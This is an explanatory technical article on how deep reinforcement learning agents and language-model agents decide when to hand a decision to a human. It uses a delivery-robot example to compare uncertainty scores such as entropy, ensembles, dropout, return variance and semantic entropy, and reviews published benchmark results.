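# When a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent Should Hand a Decision to a Human

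## What it means for a learned agent to hand over a decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. Training produces an agent, a system that chooses actions, for instance to steer a robot or play a game. An agent can make every decision alone, or it can make most of them alone and pass the rest to a person, called the expert. The handover is a deferral if the expert decides in the agent's place, and a clarification if the expert only supplies a missing fact and the agent still decides.

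In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) give the deferral problem a general form. At each time step, a coordination policy chooses whether the agent or the expert acts. The policy can use the current situation and the internal activity of the agent's network, but it has no access to the internal workings of the expert, who may be human.

### A robot with an operator on call

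A delivery robot has to cross an office building from the loading dock to a laboratory, with a remote operator on call. The *state* at any moment is the robot's position and speed, which doors are open, and where people are walking. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or calling a lift. It then receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to express what they want. In this example, the reward is +100 for arriving, −1 for every second on the way and −50 for a collision.

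The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the task. An arrival after 40 seconds brings 100 − 40 = 60, and an arrival after 70 seconds brings 30. Designers usually give later rewards less weight, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a *value function* gives the expected return from a state under that policy. A common variant is the Q-function. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) describes it as an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. If the Q-function is accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value. The agent learns by correcting Q as it receives rewards, and it occasionally takes a random action so that it also tries options that look poor.

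In a small task, Q can be a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A building seen through a camera has far too many states for that, so a *deep network*, a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, replaces the table. The network takes in sensor readings and outputs one value for each action. It also outputs values for readings unlike any in its training, and those values look no different from well-founded ones.

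### Why a trained agent still meets decisions it handles badly

Training raises an agent's average return, but individual decisions can still go wrong. One cause is that the agent sees only part of the state. A robot facing a closed door, for example, cannot see whether the corridor behind it is free. In such a task, called a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) models an exploring robot's requests for help in this way. The hidden part of the state includes the operator's skill and whether help would advance the task. The network takes a window of recent observations as input, because a single observation does not show a gradual loss of progress.

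Chance is another cause. The lift may be waiting or six floors up, so even the best possible policy will sometimes pick the slower route. Conditions also change after training, as when builders put up a partition or the robot moves to another site. Danesh and colleagues focus on this problem. Their agent has mastered its training tasks and then faces test tasks from a different distribution.

Finally, the instruction itself may not specify what the sender wants. If an agent is told to "take this to the laboratory on the second floor" and that floor has two laboratories, better driving won't help it work out which one the sender meant. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators plant 1,131 such gaps in 300 programming and database tasks. Of these, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One database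 task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) separates *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data and can be reduced with more experience, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and remains however much experience the agent has.

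Suppose the robot meets a corridor that painters have hung with plastic sheeting, and it encountered nothing similar in training. It may drive through, stop for an hour or treat the sheeting as a wall. This uncertainty is epistemic because a few hundred training runs with sheeting would remove it.

Now suppose the robot must choose between the lift and a ramp. The ramp always takes 70 seconds, for a return of 30. The lift route takes 40 seconds if the lift is waiting and 100 seconds if it is not, for a return of 60 or 0. Each happens half of the time, so its average return is also 30. After a million trips the robot will know these figures exactly, but it still won't be able to tell whether the lift will be waiting next time, and this remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric.

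The difference affects whether a request is worth making. An operator recognises plastic sheeting at once, but can only guess about the lift, as the agent does, unless the operator's screen shows where it is. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given what the agent can sense. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, make the same point about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. They note that where two categories overlap, one interpretation is that the inputs lack a feature that would separate them.

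Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also have different uses. Clements and colleagues tie the first to exploration and the second to applications where risk matters. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds another use, flagging unfamiliar behaviour in abnormal environments, which is close to what a robot in a changed building needs.

An error cannot always be classed as either random or fixable with more data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe models that are too simple for the pattern they have to learn, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. The resulting error is not random, but more data will not fix it. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, found similarly mixed cases in agents that learn by copying a teacher. Situations that look alike to the agent can have different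 demonstrated actions because the sensors are noisy, the teacher was inconsistent, or the teacher sees something the agent does not. More demonstrations help in some of these cases and add to the confusion in others.

### Asking to learn and asking to avoid a mistake

A request for help during training is meant to speed up learning. In *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents (Student Abstract)*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues direct limited advice to states where the agent is uncertain about the best action. Torrey and Taylor let a teaching program advise a learning program a fixed number of times, in a driving puzzle and in the arcade game Pac-Man, and found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Researchers measure the benefit of such advice by how quickly the learner's return rises.

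A request for help during deployment protects the task at hand, and the agent may learn nothing from it. Danesh and colleagues study a hard version of this setting, in which the expert is absent while the agent learns when to ask and is available only at test time. They score the agent by its return on the test tasks minus a penalty for the expert's time.

The two purposes can call for different questions. During training, it makes sense for a robot to ask about a harmless oddity it will meet every day, since one answer helps on many later trips. A robot at work has little reason to interrupt an operator over something harmless. Chernova and Veloso's agent serves both purposes at once. It pauses, carries out the action the teacher demonstrates and adds that action to its training data, so its requests become rarer with practice. People also shape agents in other ways. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement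 Learning* (Retzlaff and colleagues, 2024) identifies four phases of human involvement, from development to deployment.

### Watching and being asked

The operator could also watch the robot and step in when something looks wrong. This requires no doubt score, but the operator has to keep watching for the whole journey. Jiang and colleagues compared the two arrangements with 20 participants, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site. A conventional planner drove the robot, and the learned part was the policy for requesting help. Each participant worked three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the learned policy. In every session, they also had to check the robot's object detections on another part of the screen.

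| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on perceived workload, where lower scores are better. The learned requests did significantly better than both alternatives on area and workload. The fixed rule gained only 27 square metres over no alerts, while the spread between participants was more than 100 square metres. The requests therefore helped people who had other work to do, and most of the gain in area depended on their timing.

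A human who watches the agent can still catch mistakes that the agent doesn't ask about, since an agent that is confidently wrong makes no request. In a simulated driving task, Chernova and Veloso found that the agent needed fewer demonstrations when it chose the moments for them than when the teacher did. They also found that the teacher's corrections of mistakes the agent made without asking for help were critical to the final quality of the policy. The agent learned best when it both requested demonstrations and received corrections.

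### Threshold, ask rate and the performance curve

Most asking methods compute a doubt score for the current state. The agent makes a request if the score is above a *threshold* and acts if it is below. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form for a classifier, which uses confidence instead of doubt. The classifier outputs the most probable category if its estimated probability is at least a threshold t, and otherwise outputs a rejection.

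The score can come from a fixed rule instead of a network. The rule in the study by Jiang and colleagues raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. An agent can also combine scores. Chernova and Veloso's agent acts alone only if its confidence is high enough and the present state is close enough to an earlier demonstration. They added the distance check because a classifier can be most confident in a region that is surrounded by training examples but contains none.

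The *ask rate* is the share of decisions or time steps on which the agent makes a request. Moving the threshold changes the ask rate. Researchers compare asking methods by plotting each one's curve of performance against ask rate.

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 separate decisions and would get 900 right alone, while the operator is always right. With *random asking*, the agent asks with a fixed probability whatever the situation, so an ask rate of 10% sends 100 decisions to the operator. On average, the robot would have got 10 of those wrong, so the number of correct decisions rises to 910. A perfect doubt score would send exactly the 100 decisions the robot would get wrong, raising the number to 1,000. Every method gets 900 right with no requests and 1,000 right when the operator decides everything. If correct decisions are plotted against ask rate, random asking gives a straight line between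 those two points, and a doubt score is useful only if its results lie above that line.

On an actual journey, each decision affects later ones, so the line need not be straight. A wrong turn changes what the robot meets afterwards, and the robot's next action may undo a correct one by the operator.

There are two related curves in the literature. The accuracy-reject curve, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe, shows accuracy on only the cases the model keeps. Rejecting cases at random leaves that accuracy flat, and the curve does not include the expert's mistakes. Danesh and colleagues vary the penalty for using the expert. For each step the expert takes, they subtract α times the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. At α = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert earns a total of roughly zero. They compute the mean return at six values of α and take the area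 under the resulting curve, which summarizes performance across low and high penalties in one number.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea began with classification with a reject option, where a classifier can decline to label a case. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow, who in papers from 1957 and 1970 derived the optimal rule for rejecting cases and showed how the rejection rate relates to the error rate on accepted cases. Later researchers distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases near the border between categories, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data.

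Active learning also involves choosing when to ask a person, but its aim is to learn from as few labelled examples as possible. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) begins with Dana Angluin's 1988 work, in which the learner could make up its own examples. When Baum and Lang tried this on handwriting in 1992, human labellers struggled because many of the generated images contained no recognisable character. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) instead had the learner take real examples as they arrived and decide whether to ask about each one, the same choice the robot faces in the corridor. Random selection was already the baseline for comparison. In one test that Settles reports, a program sorting baseball from hockey articles reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels on the examples it was least sure of, compared with 73% after 30 labels on random examples.

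Research on giving advice to reinforcement learners followed in the 1990s. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, showed that good advice raised expected reward at any stage of training. In the same year, Jeffery Clouse's "Ask For Help" had the agent request advice when its value estimates for all actions were nearly equal. This signal is weak because equal values can also mean that the choice makes no difference on average, as the lift and the ramp show. Torrey and Taylor later measured a state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest action values in a fully trained teacher's Q-function.

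In their scheme, the teacher decided when to give advice. Later work let the learner decide when to ask for it, because, as *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts, it is impractical to require a teacher's constant attention. In deep reinforcement learning, requests from the learner became the main approach.

### Agents built on language models

A language model agent fits the same description. Its state is the text so far: the instruction, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. Its actions are the next command, the next edit or a question to the user. If developers train it by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests, an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly gets the same reward as one that asks about it. Trinh and colleagues make this criticism of commonly used benchmarks.

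The paper's own tasks each contain three to five gaps in the information provided, and an agent must close all of them to pass. A second model plays the expert and gives a stored answer only when a question targets a gap. With all the information supplied at the start, Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask, it solved 39.3%. On the software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Because the paper uses only tasks that guessing could not solve, these figures measure how well the model notices gaps, not how often gaps occur in ordinary work.

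An agent discovers many of the gaps only while working, as the robot discovers the partition. When Trinh and colleagues gave the same model the database instructions without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. They also trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both the share of gaps it resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

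## Measuring how unsure the agent is

An agent computes its doubt score from information available when it makes the decision, such as sensor readings or its network's outputs. Some scores require no extra computation, while others require several networks or a hundred passes through one. Scores also differ in which situations raise them. For example, a score that rises when the agent faces plastic sheeting may not rise at the lift.

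### Scores from the action probabilities

Many agents have a policy network with one output per action. These raw outputs, the logits, go through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the logit for action a, and the sum runs over all actions b. A Q-network outputs values instead of probabilities, but the same function works on them. The resulting probabilities then depend on the size of the rewards, and multiplying every reward by ten makes them far more extreme.

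The simplest score is the *highest probability*, where a low value means doubt. The *margin* is the gap between the highest and the second-highest probability. *Entropy* uses all of them:

H = −Σ p(a)·ln p(a)

The entropy of the agent's action probabilities is zero when one action has all the probability, and largest when all actions are equally likely. With four actions, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39.

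Suppose the delivery robot can drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. In an empty corridor, its network gives 0.97 to driving forward and 0.01 to each of the others. The entropy is −0.97·ln 0.97 − 3·0.01·ln 0.01, which is 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17. At a junction, the network gives 0.50 to turning left, 0.48 to turning right and 0.01 to each of the other two, and the entropy is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.79. A cluttered hall completes the comparison:

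| Situation | Action probabilities | Highest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Junction | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Cluttered hall | 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.24 |

The agent is most unsure at the junction according to the margin and in the hall according to entropy, while the highest probability is the same in both places. An agent with a limited number of requests would therefore use them in different places depending on the score.

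A high uncertainty score does not always mean that the agent lacks knowledge, because both turns at the junction may lead to the laboratory equally fast. The same is true of nearly equal action values in Clouse's early method. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity as an open problem for agents built on language models, where several next steps are often valid and the score does not show whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good options.

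Softmax also discards information. Logits of 6, 2, 2, 2 and logits of 2, −2, −2, −2 give exactly the same probabilities, with 0.95 for the first action. The *energy* score keeps the overall level of the logits:

E = −ln Σ exp(z(a))

The energy is −6.05 in the first case and −2.05 in the second. Networks often produce larger logits for inputs that resemble their training data, so a higher energy can point to an unfamiliar situation. For the same reason, so can a low value of the highest logit, taken before softmax. Danesh and colleagues test the highest logit, along with the margin and entropy, in changed environments.

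All of these scores come from a single pass that the agent makes anyway, but they depend on one network's outputs, which mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A robot that encounters plastic sheeting for the first time may still assign a probability of 0.97 to driving forward, and every score based on probabilities will then show as little uncertainty as it would in an empty corridor.

### Disagreement among several networks

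One way to measure how unsure the agent is is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of its network, each with different random starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The copies' outputs converge where experience is plentiful, because the copies fit the same data. Where experience is scarce, the outputs depend more on each copy's starting weights and sample, so they tend to differ.

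For agents with a Q-function, a common score takes the variance of each action's value across the networks and averages it over the actions:

u(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)]

The sum is over all actions, |A| is the number of actions, and N is the number of networks. Da Silva and colleagues use this formula in RCMP, their method for directing advice to states where the agent is uncertain.

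Suppose three networks estimate the value of two actions in a familiar corridor. Their estimates are 58, 60 and 62 for driving on, and 39, 40 and 41 for waiting. The variances are 2.7 and 0.7, so the score, which is their average, is 1.7. In front of the plastic sheeting, the same networks' estimates are 60, 20 and −20 for driving on, and 30, 20 and 10 for waiting. The variances are now 1,067 and 67, and the score is 567.

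At the lift, by contrast, the score stays low because, after enough trips, all three networks predict the route's average return of 30, even though a single trip returns either 60 or 0. Disagreement therefore measures epistemic uncertainty but misses most aleatoric uncertainty.

Training, storing and running N networks takes roughly N times as much compute and memory as one. A single network body with several output heads needs less, but the heads share most of their weights and can share mistakes too. Separate networks can also share mistakes, though to a lesser degree. If every network values the sheeting like an ordinary open corridor, their estimates agree and the agent drives on. The score is also in squared units of return, so doubling all rewards quadruples it, and a threshold chosen for one task doesn't carry over to another.

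### Dropout left on at run time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. If they leave it on, each pass through the network gives a slightly different output for the same input. The spread of these outputs over many passes serves as a measure of uncertainty, as disagreement between networks does in an ensemble. This method requires training only one network, but each decision needs many passes.

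Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, use dropout in this way to decide when a trained agent should consult a language model. Their system, ASK, has no human expert. At each step it runs the policy network 100 times with 20% dropout, which gives 100 sets of action probabilities p₁ to p_N and their mean p̄. From these it computes two quantities:

epistemic: Uₑ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a)·ln[pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]

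aleatoric: Uₐ = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a)·ln pᵢ(a)

Uₑ measures how far the individual passes lie from their mean, and Uₐ is the average entropy of the passes. For example, an agent might have two actions and make two passes. If one pass gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, each pass fairly strongly favors a different action, so Uₐ is 0.33 and Uₑ is 0.37. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, they are identical and favor neither action, so Uₐ is 0.69 and Uₑ is zero.

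ASK adds the two quantities and consults the language model if the sum reaches a threshold. The sum is 0.69 in both cases because Uₑ + Uₐ always equals the entropy of the mean distribution p̄. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore has no effect on when ASK consults the model. "Aleatoric" is also a loose label here, since Uₐ measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions and does not estimate randomness in the environment.

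The experiments use FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The language model receives the policy's suggested action and a description of the neighbouring squares, and replies with one action. Monteiro and colleagues tried seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tuned the threshold separately for different set-ups.

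On new maps of the same size as those in training, the policy alone averaged 0.93, 0.86 and 0.79 on grids of 6×6, 7×7 and 8×8 squares. No language model raised any of these figures by more than 0.01. On the largest grid, the model with 3 billion parameters overrode the policy most often, and the average fell to 0.71.

The results changed when a policy trained on 8×8 grids had to cross smaller ones. Alone, it scored between 0.00 and 0.01. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.95 on 4×4 grids and 0.58 on 7×7 grids. With the 72-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.95 and 0.68. The intervention rate in the paper's table is 100% for every model on every smaller grid, which means the doubt score was above the threshold at every step. Monteiro and colleagues present the gain as a benefit of asking when uncertain, but it came from constant consultation and does not show whether the score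 can identify the right moments to ask. It is also unclear how much the policy's suggestions added, because the language models were tested without the policy only on maps of the same size as in training.

### Variance of the return

Another approach is to measure how much the outcome of the whole task could vary. If returns from the present state range from very good to very bad, an expert may be able to improve the result. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called HULA. The agent trains without an expert and learns the variance of its return, then asks for help at run time when the variance exceeds a threshold.

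The agent cannot observe a variance directly, but it can learn one step by step, much as it learns its Q-function. Let G be the return from now on, r the immediate reward and G' the return from the next step on. Then

G = r + γG'

Squaring both sides gives

G² = r² + 2γrG' + γ²G'²

Now take the average over everything that may happen. Write Q for the average of G and M for the average of G², which statisticians call the second moment. Q' and M' are the same quantities from the next step on, averaged over the possible next states. For a given reward r, this gives

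M = r² + 2γrQ' + γ²M'

variance = M − Q²

The agent keeps one network for Q and another for M. After each training step, it computes the right-hand side of the recursion from its current estimates and moves M a little towards the result.

Singi and colleagues print the recursion without the factor r in the middle term. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) has the correct form. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and nothing before that, with no discounting and a 50% chance of success. At a step with no reward, the correct recursion gives M = 0 + 0 + 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Without the factor r, M is 0 + 1 + 0.5 and the variance is 1.25, which is impossible for a return between 0 and 1. The variance maps that HULA learned resemble the true ones, so the error may be only in the printed equation.

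If a task returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent with probability p of success has a return variance of p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and 0.0475 at 95%, where the agent would normally carry on alone. But it is also 0.0475 at 5%, so an agent that is almost sure to fail doesn't ask for help either. Singi and colleagues argue that low variance leaves fewer ways for help to matter, which is true when the agent is almost sure to succeed but not when it is almost sure to fail. An agent could avoid this problem by checking the expected return as well as the variance.

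The experiments used three grid worlds. In two of them the agent knew its exact position, but the floor was slippery, so it moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. One of these worlds had traps to avoid, and the other had a risky shortcut. In the third world the agent saw only the 5×5 squares around it, and different places could look identical. The expert always gave the best action. Its actions also never slipped on the slippery floors, which a human operator could not achieve just by choosing a direction.

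HULA's variance estimates were mostly accurate. Singi and colleagues ran the finished policy many times to find the states with the highest actual variance, then checked how many of them HULA had also ranked highest. HULA found four of the top five and eight of the top ten in the trap world, and four of five and seven of ten in the partly visible world. It did worse in the shortcut world, where it found one of five and six of ten.

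Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that could call the expert during training, as an extra action with a penalty. Training each such agent on the slippery worlds took about 70,000 calls. In the trap world, the two did equally well for the same number of calls at run time. In the partly visible world, HULA did better with more than two and up to eight calls, and the two did equally well with more than eight. In the shortcut world, the agent trained with the expert earned more reward. It had learned to head for the risky passage because help would be available there, while HULA, which had learned to act alone, avoided it. A doubt score added after training does not change where the agent goes between requests. The study did not include an agent that asked at random, so the results show that HULA makes good use of a few calls, but not how much of the benefit comes from their timing.

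Return variance reflects both chance and what the agent doesn't know. At the lift, where a trip returns 60 or 0, the variance is 900 however well the robot knows the building. On the ramp it is zero. The robot would therefore keep calling the operator about the lift, even if the operator could only guess too. The same kind of score led to useful requests in the partly visible grid, because the expert could see things the agent couldn't.

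The variance is also the output of trained networks, so in a situation unlike the training data it is as unreliable as the Q-values. Subtracting Q² from the second moment M can also give a negative variance, because the two are estimated separately. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) describes a way to learn the variance V without the second moment. At each step, the method computes the prediction error δ = r + γQ' − Q and moves V towards δ² + γ²V', so V builds up from the squared errors at successive steps.

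### Ensembles, dropout and variance networks compared

Researchers who build asking agents have mostly chosen ensembles or dropout without comparing them. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, tested both against a third option, the variance network. It has two outputs for each action, a mean μ and a variance σ², and learns them by minimising

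(y − μ)² + λ·[(y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²]

The target y is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Inside the brackets, a large σ² reduces the penalty for a prediction error, but the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with σ². The network therefore learns to raise σ² only where the targets vary widely. The factor λ sets the weight of this part.

The result mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, but more narrowly than HULA's measure does. It covers the variance of the next step's target but not the variance from later steps. When a robot is in the corridor before the lift, its next metre is predictable, so a variance network would give it a low score even though the return variance is already high.

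In Nuttall's experiments, a learning agent could ask a trained agent for up to 2,000 actions while practising four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Each result averages 15 runs with settings tuned for the method and the task. The table gives the total score over training, where higher is better.

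| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 | 1,166 |
| Acrobot | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 | −15,176 |
| Mountain Car | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 | −11,712 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 | 1,135 |

The variance network did significantly better than the ensemble on the first two tasks and about as well on the other two. Dropout did worst on every task. By episode 100 of Cartpole, the variance network had used 409 requests, while the ensemble had used 1,653 and dropout had used all 2,000. But in Mountain Car, the variance network had used all 2,000 by episode 150, when the ensemble had used only 174.

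On Cartpole, the dropout score kept rising during training and never fell below the threshold after episode 15. The dropout agent used up its 2,000 requests within the first 25 episodes, and at episode 30 it earned only 30 of a possible 200 points. The ensemble agent, by contrast, made hardly any requests in its first 30 episodes, when it had the most to learn.

The order on Lunar Lander also changed under another threshold rule, which compares each score with the agent's own recent scores. The variance network reached 3,227, dropout 1,557 and the ensemble 934. This makes it hard to attribute the results to the uncertainty measure alone. The thesis compares asking for advice with getting none, but not with an agent that uses the same 2,000 requests at random.

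Nuttall also examined calibration, which here means that a 90% interval around a prediction contains the true value 90% of the time. On a simple curve-fitting problem with random noise, the variance network was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.003, compared with 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. On the Q-values of the four tasks, none of the three was well calibrated, and most estimates were too low. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, although the two had scored about the same with a fixed threshold. A badly scaled uncertainty score can still lead to sensible requests for help if it is highest in the situations where the agent most needs help and the threshold suits its scale.

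### Distance from the training data

Other methods measure how far the current situation is from those in training, without using the agent's outputs. As a simple example, Chernova and Veloso measure the distance to the nearest demonstration. Raw distance is a poor guide for camera images, because a harmless change in lighting alters every pixel while a dangerous missing floor tile alters only a few.

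Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, learns a more useful distance. A network φ turns each input x into a short list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Training pulls the points for all training inputs towards a fixed centre c by minimising the average of

‖φ(x) − c‖²

At run time, the same squared distance is the doubt score. Inputs like those in training land near the centre, and designers hope that others land further out. The input can be the camera image or the internal activity of the agent's own network. Training can produce a trivial solution in which φ sends every input to c, making the score always zero. Designers prevent this by restricting the network's form, for example by leaving out the constant terms in its layers.

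Danesh and colleagues use Deep SVDD as one way to decide when the agent should hand control to the expert. It suits their setting because it needs only data from the training tasks and no calls to the expert. It adds one network and one extra pass per decision.

Random network distillation similarly trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the situations the agent meets. The copying error is low in situations the agent has met often and high elsewhere, so it measures novelty. Nuttall reports that Ilhan and Liebana used this method in 2020 to let a learning agent decide when to request advice, which worked better than giving all the advice at the start.

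Distance scores measure unfamiliarity, which is only one source of epistemic uncertainty. They don't depend on how well the agent performs its task. A robot that still takes the wrong turn at a confusing junction after passing it a thousand times gets a low score there. Fresh paint in a corridor produces a high score, even though it doesn't affect how the robot should drive.

### Scores for agents built on language models

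A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. These probabilities serve the same purpose as a policy network's action probabilities. The usual uncertainty score is the average of −ln p over the tokens the model has written, where p is a token's probability, or the average entropy across those tokens. Averaging keeps a long answer from scoring as more uncertain than a short one simply because it has more tokens.

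These scores require no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues note that many leading models do not consistently give outside users token probabilities. The scores also measure doubt about wording as well as content. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them.

Measuring agreement between samples avoids both problems. The system asks the model the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. To compute *semantic entropy*, a second model sorts the answers into groups by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups. Suppose the delivery robot's language model writes ten differently worded answers to the question of which laboratory the sender meant. Six mean the chemistry laboratory and four the physics laboratory. The entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 if every wording counts as a different answer, but only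 0.67 if the answers are grouped by meaning.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why this is harder for actions than for answers. Two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical commands may have different effects if something has changed in between. The amount of computation also grows with the length of the task. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations, even before comparing their meanings.

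The third option is to have the model state its confidence, for example as a percentage next to each action. This works with any model and takes one extra line of output. But no theory guarantees that the stated number matches the actual chance of success, and earlier studies that Lin and colleagues review found the numbers too high and sensitive to the wording of the request. Developers with access to the model's internal activity can instead train a small classifier on it to predict errors, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

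The separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is difficult for these agents. It needs several plausible models to compare, and a deployed language model is only one. If that model is treated as the only possibility, the formula puts all of the uncertainty under aleatoric, even when the model simply lacks a fact. Yet the distinction matters for what the agent should do next. From a review of 120 papers, Lin and colleagues identify five sources of uncertainty and match each with a response:

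| Source | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The instruction has several valid readings | Ask for clarification |
| Epistemic | The model lacks a fact or has an outdated one | Look it up, or defer |
| Tool or environment | Search results contradict each other | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated | An early misreading affects later steps | Replan or go back |
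| Between agents | Several agents agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

The last three can overlap with the first two. For instance, an unreliable tool causes epistemic uncertainty if the agent does not know how unreliable the tool is. Lin and colleagues also sort the papers by method and by the stage of the agent's work, such as planning, retrieval or memory. The agent cannot determine the right response from a single doubt score.

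Measurements so far give little support to any of the scores that are easy to compute. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer service for a shop and a telephone company. Token probabilities, token entropy and stated confidence had AUROC values between 0.47 and 0.69. They averaged each score over the finished conversation, so an agent deciding partway through would have had less information.

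Lin and colleagues had the agent state, at each step, its confidence in the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. The tasks were HotpotQA, where the agent searches for facts to answer a question in at most six steps, and ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. For comparison, they built a predictor that used only the number of steps taken so far.

| AUROC for final success | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step count alone |
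|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

In the household tasks, the step count predicted failure better than the model's own forecast did, because failing attempts tend to run until the step limit. Llama's forecast was worse than guessing because its stated confidence tended to be higher for attempts that failed. On HotpotQA, the forecast's small lead over the step count is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lin and colleagues also ran HotpotQA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, and found that both stated measures ranked attempts better than the step count did.

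They then adjusted Llama's forecasts to match the observed success rate. The adjusted forecasts had almost no calibration error, but they were nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.50. An agent with such a score would have the right confidence on average but couldn't use it to decide when to ask a human.

Multiplying the step confidences to get the chance that every step succeeds assumes that the steps are independent. In the Qwen runs on ALFWorld, good steps tended to follow good steps, so multiplying underestimated the chance of success. The product of the actual success rates over the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of attempts got through those steps without a wrong move.

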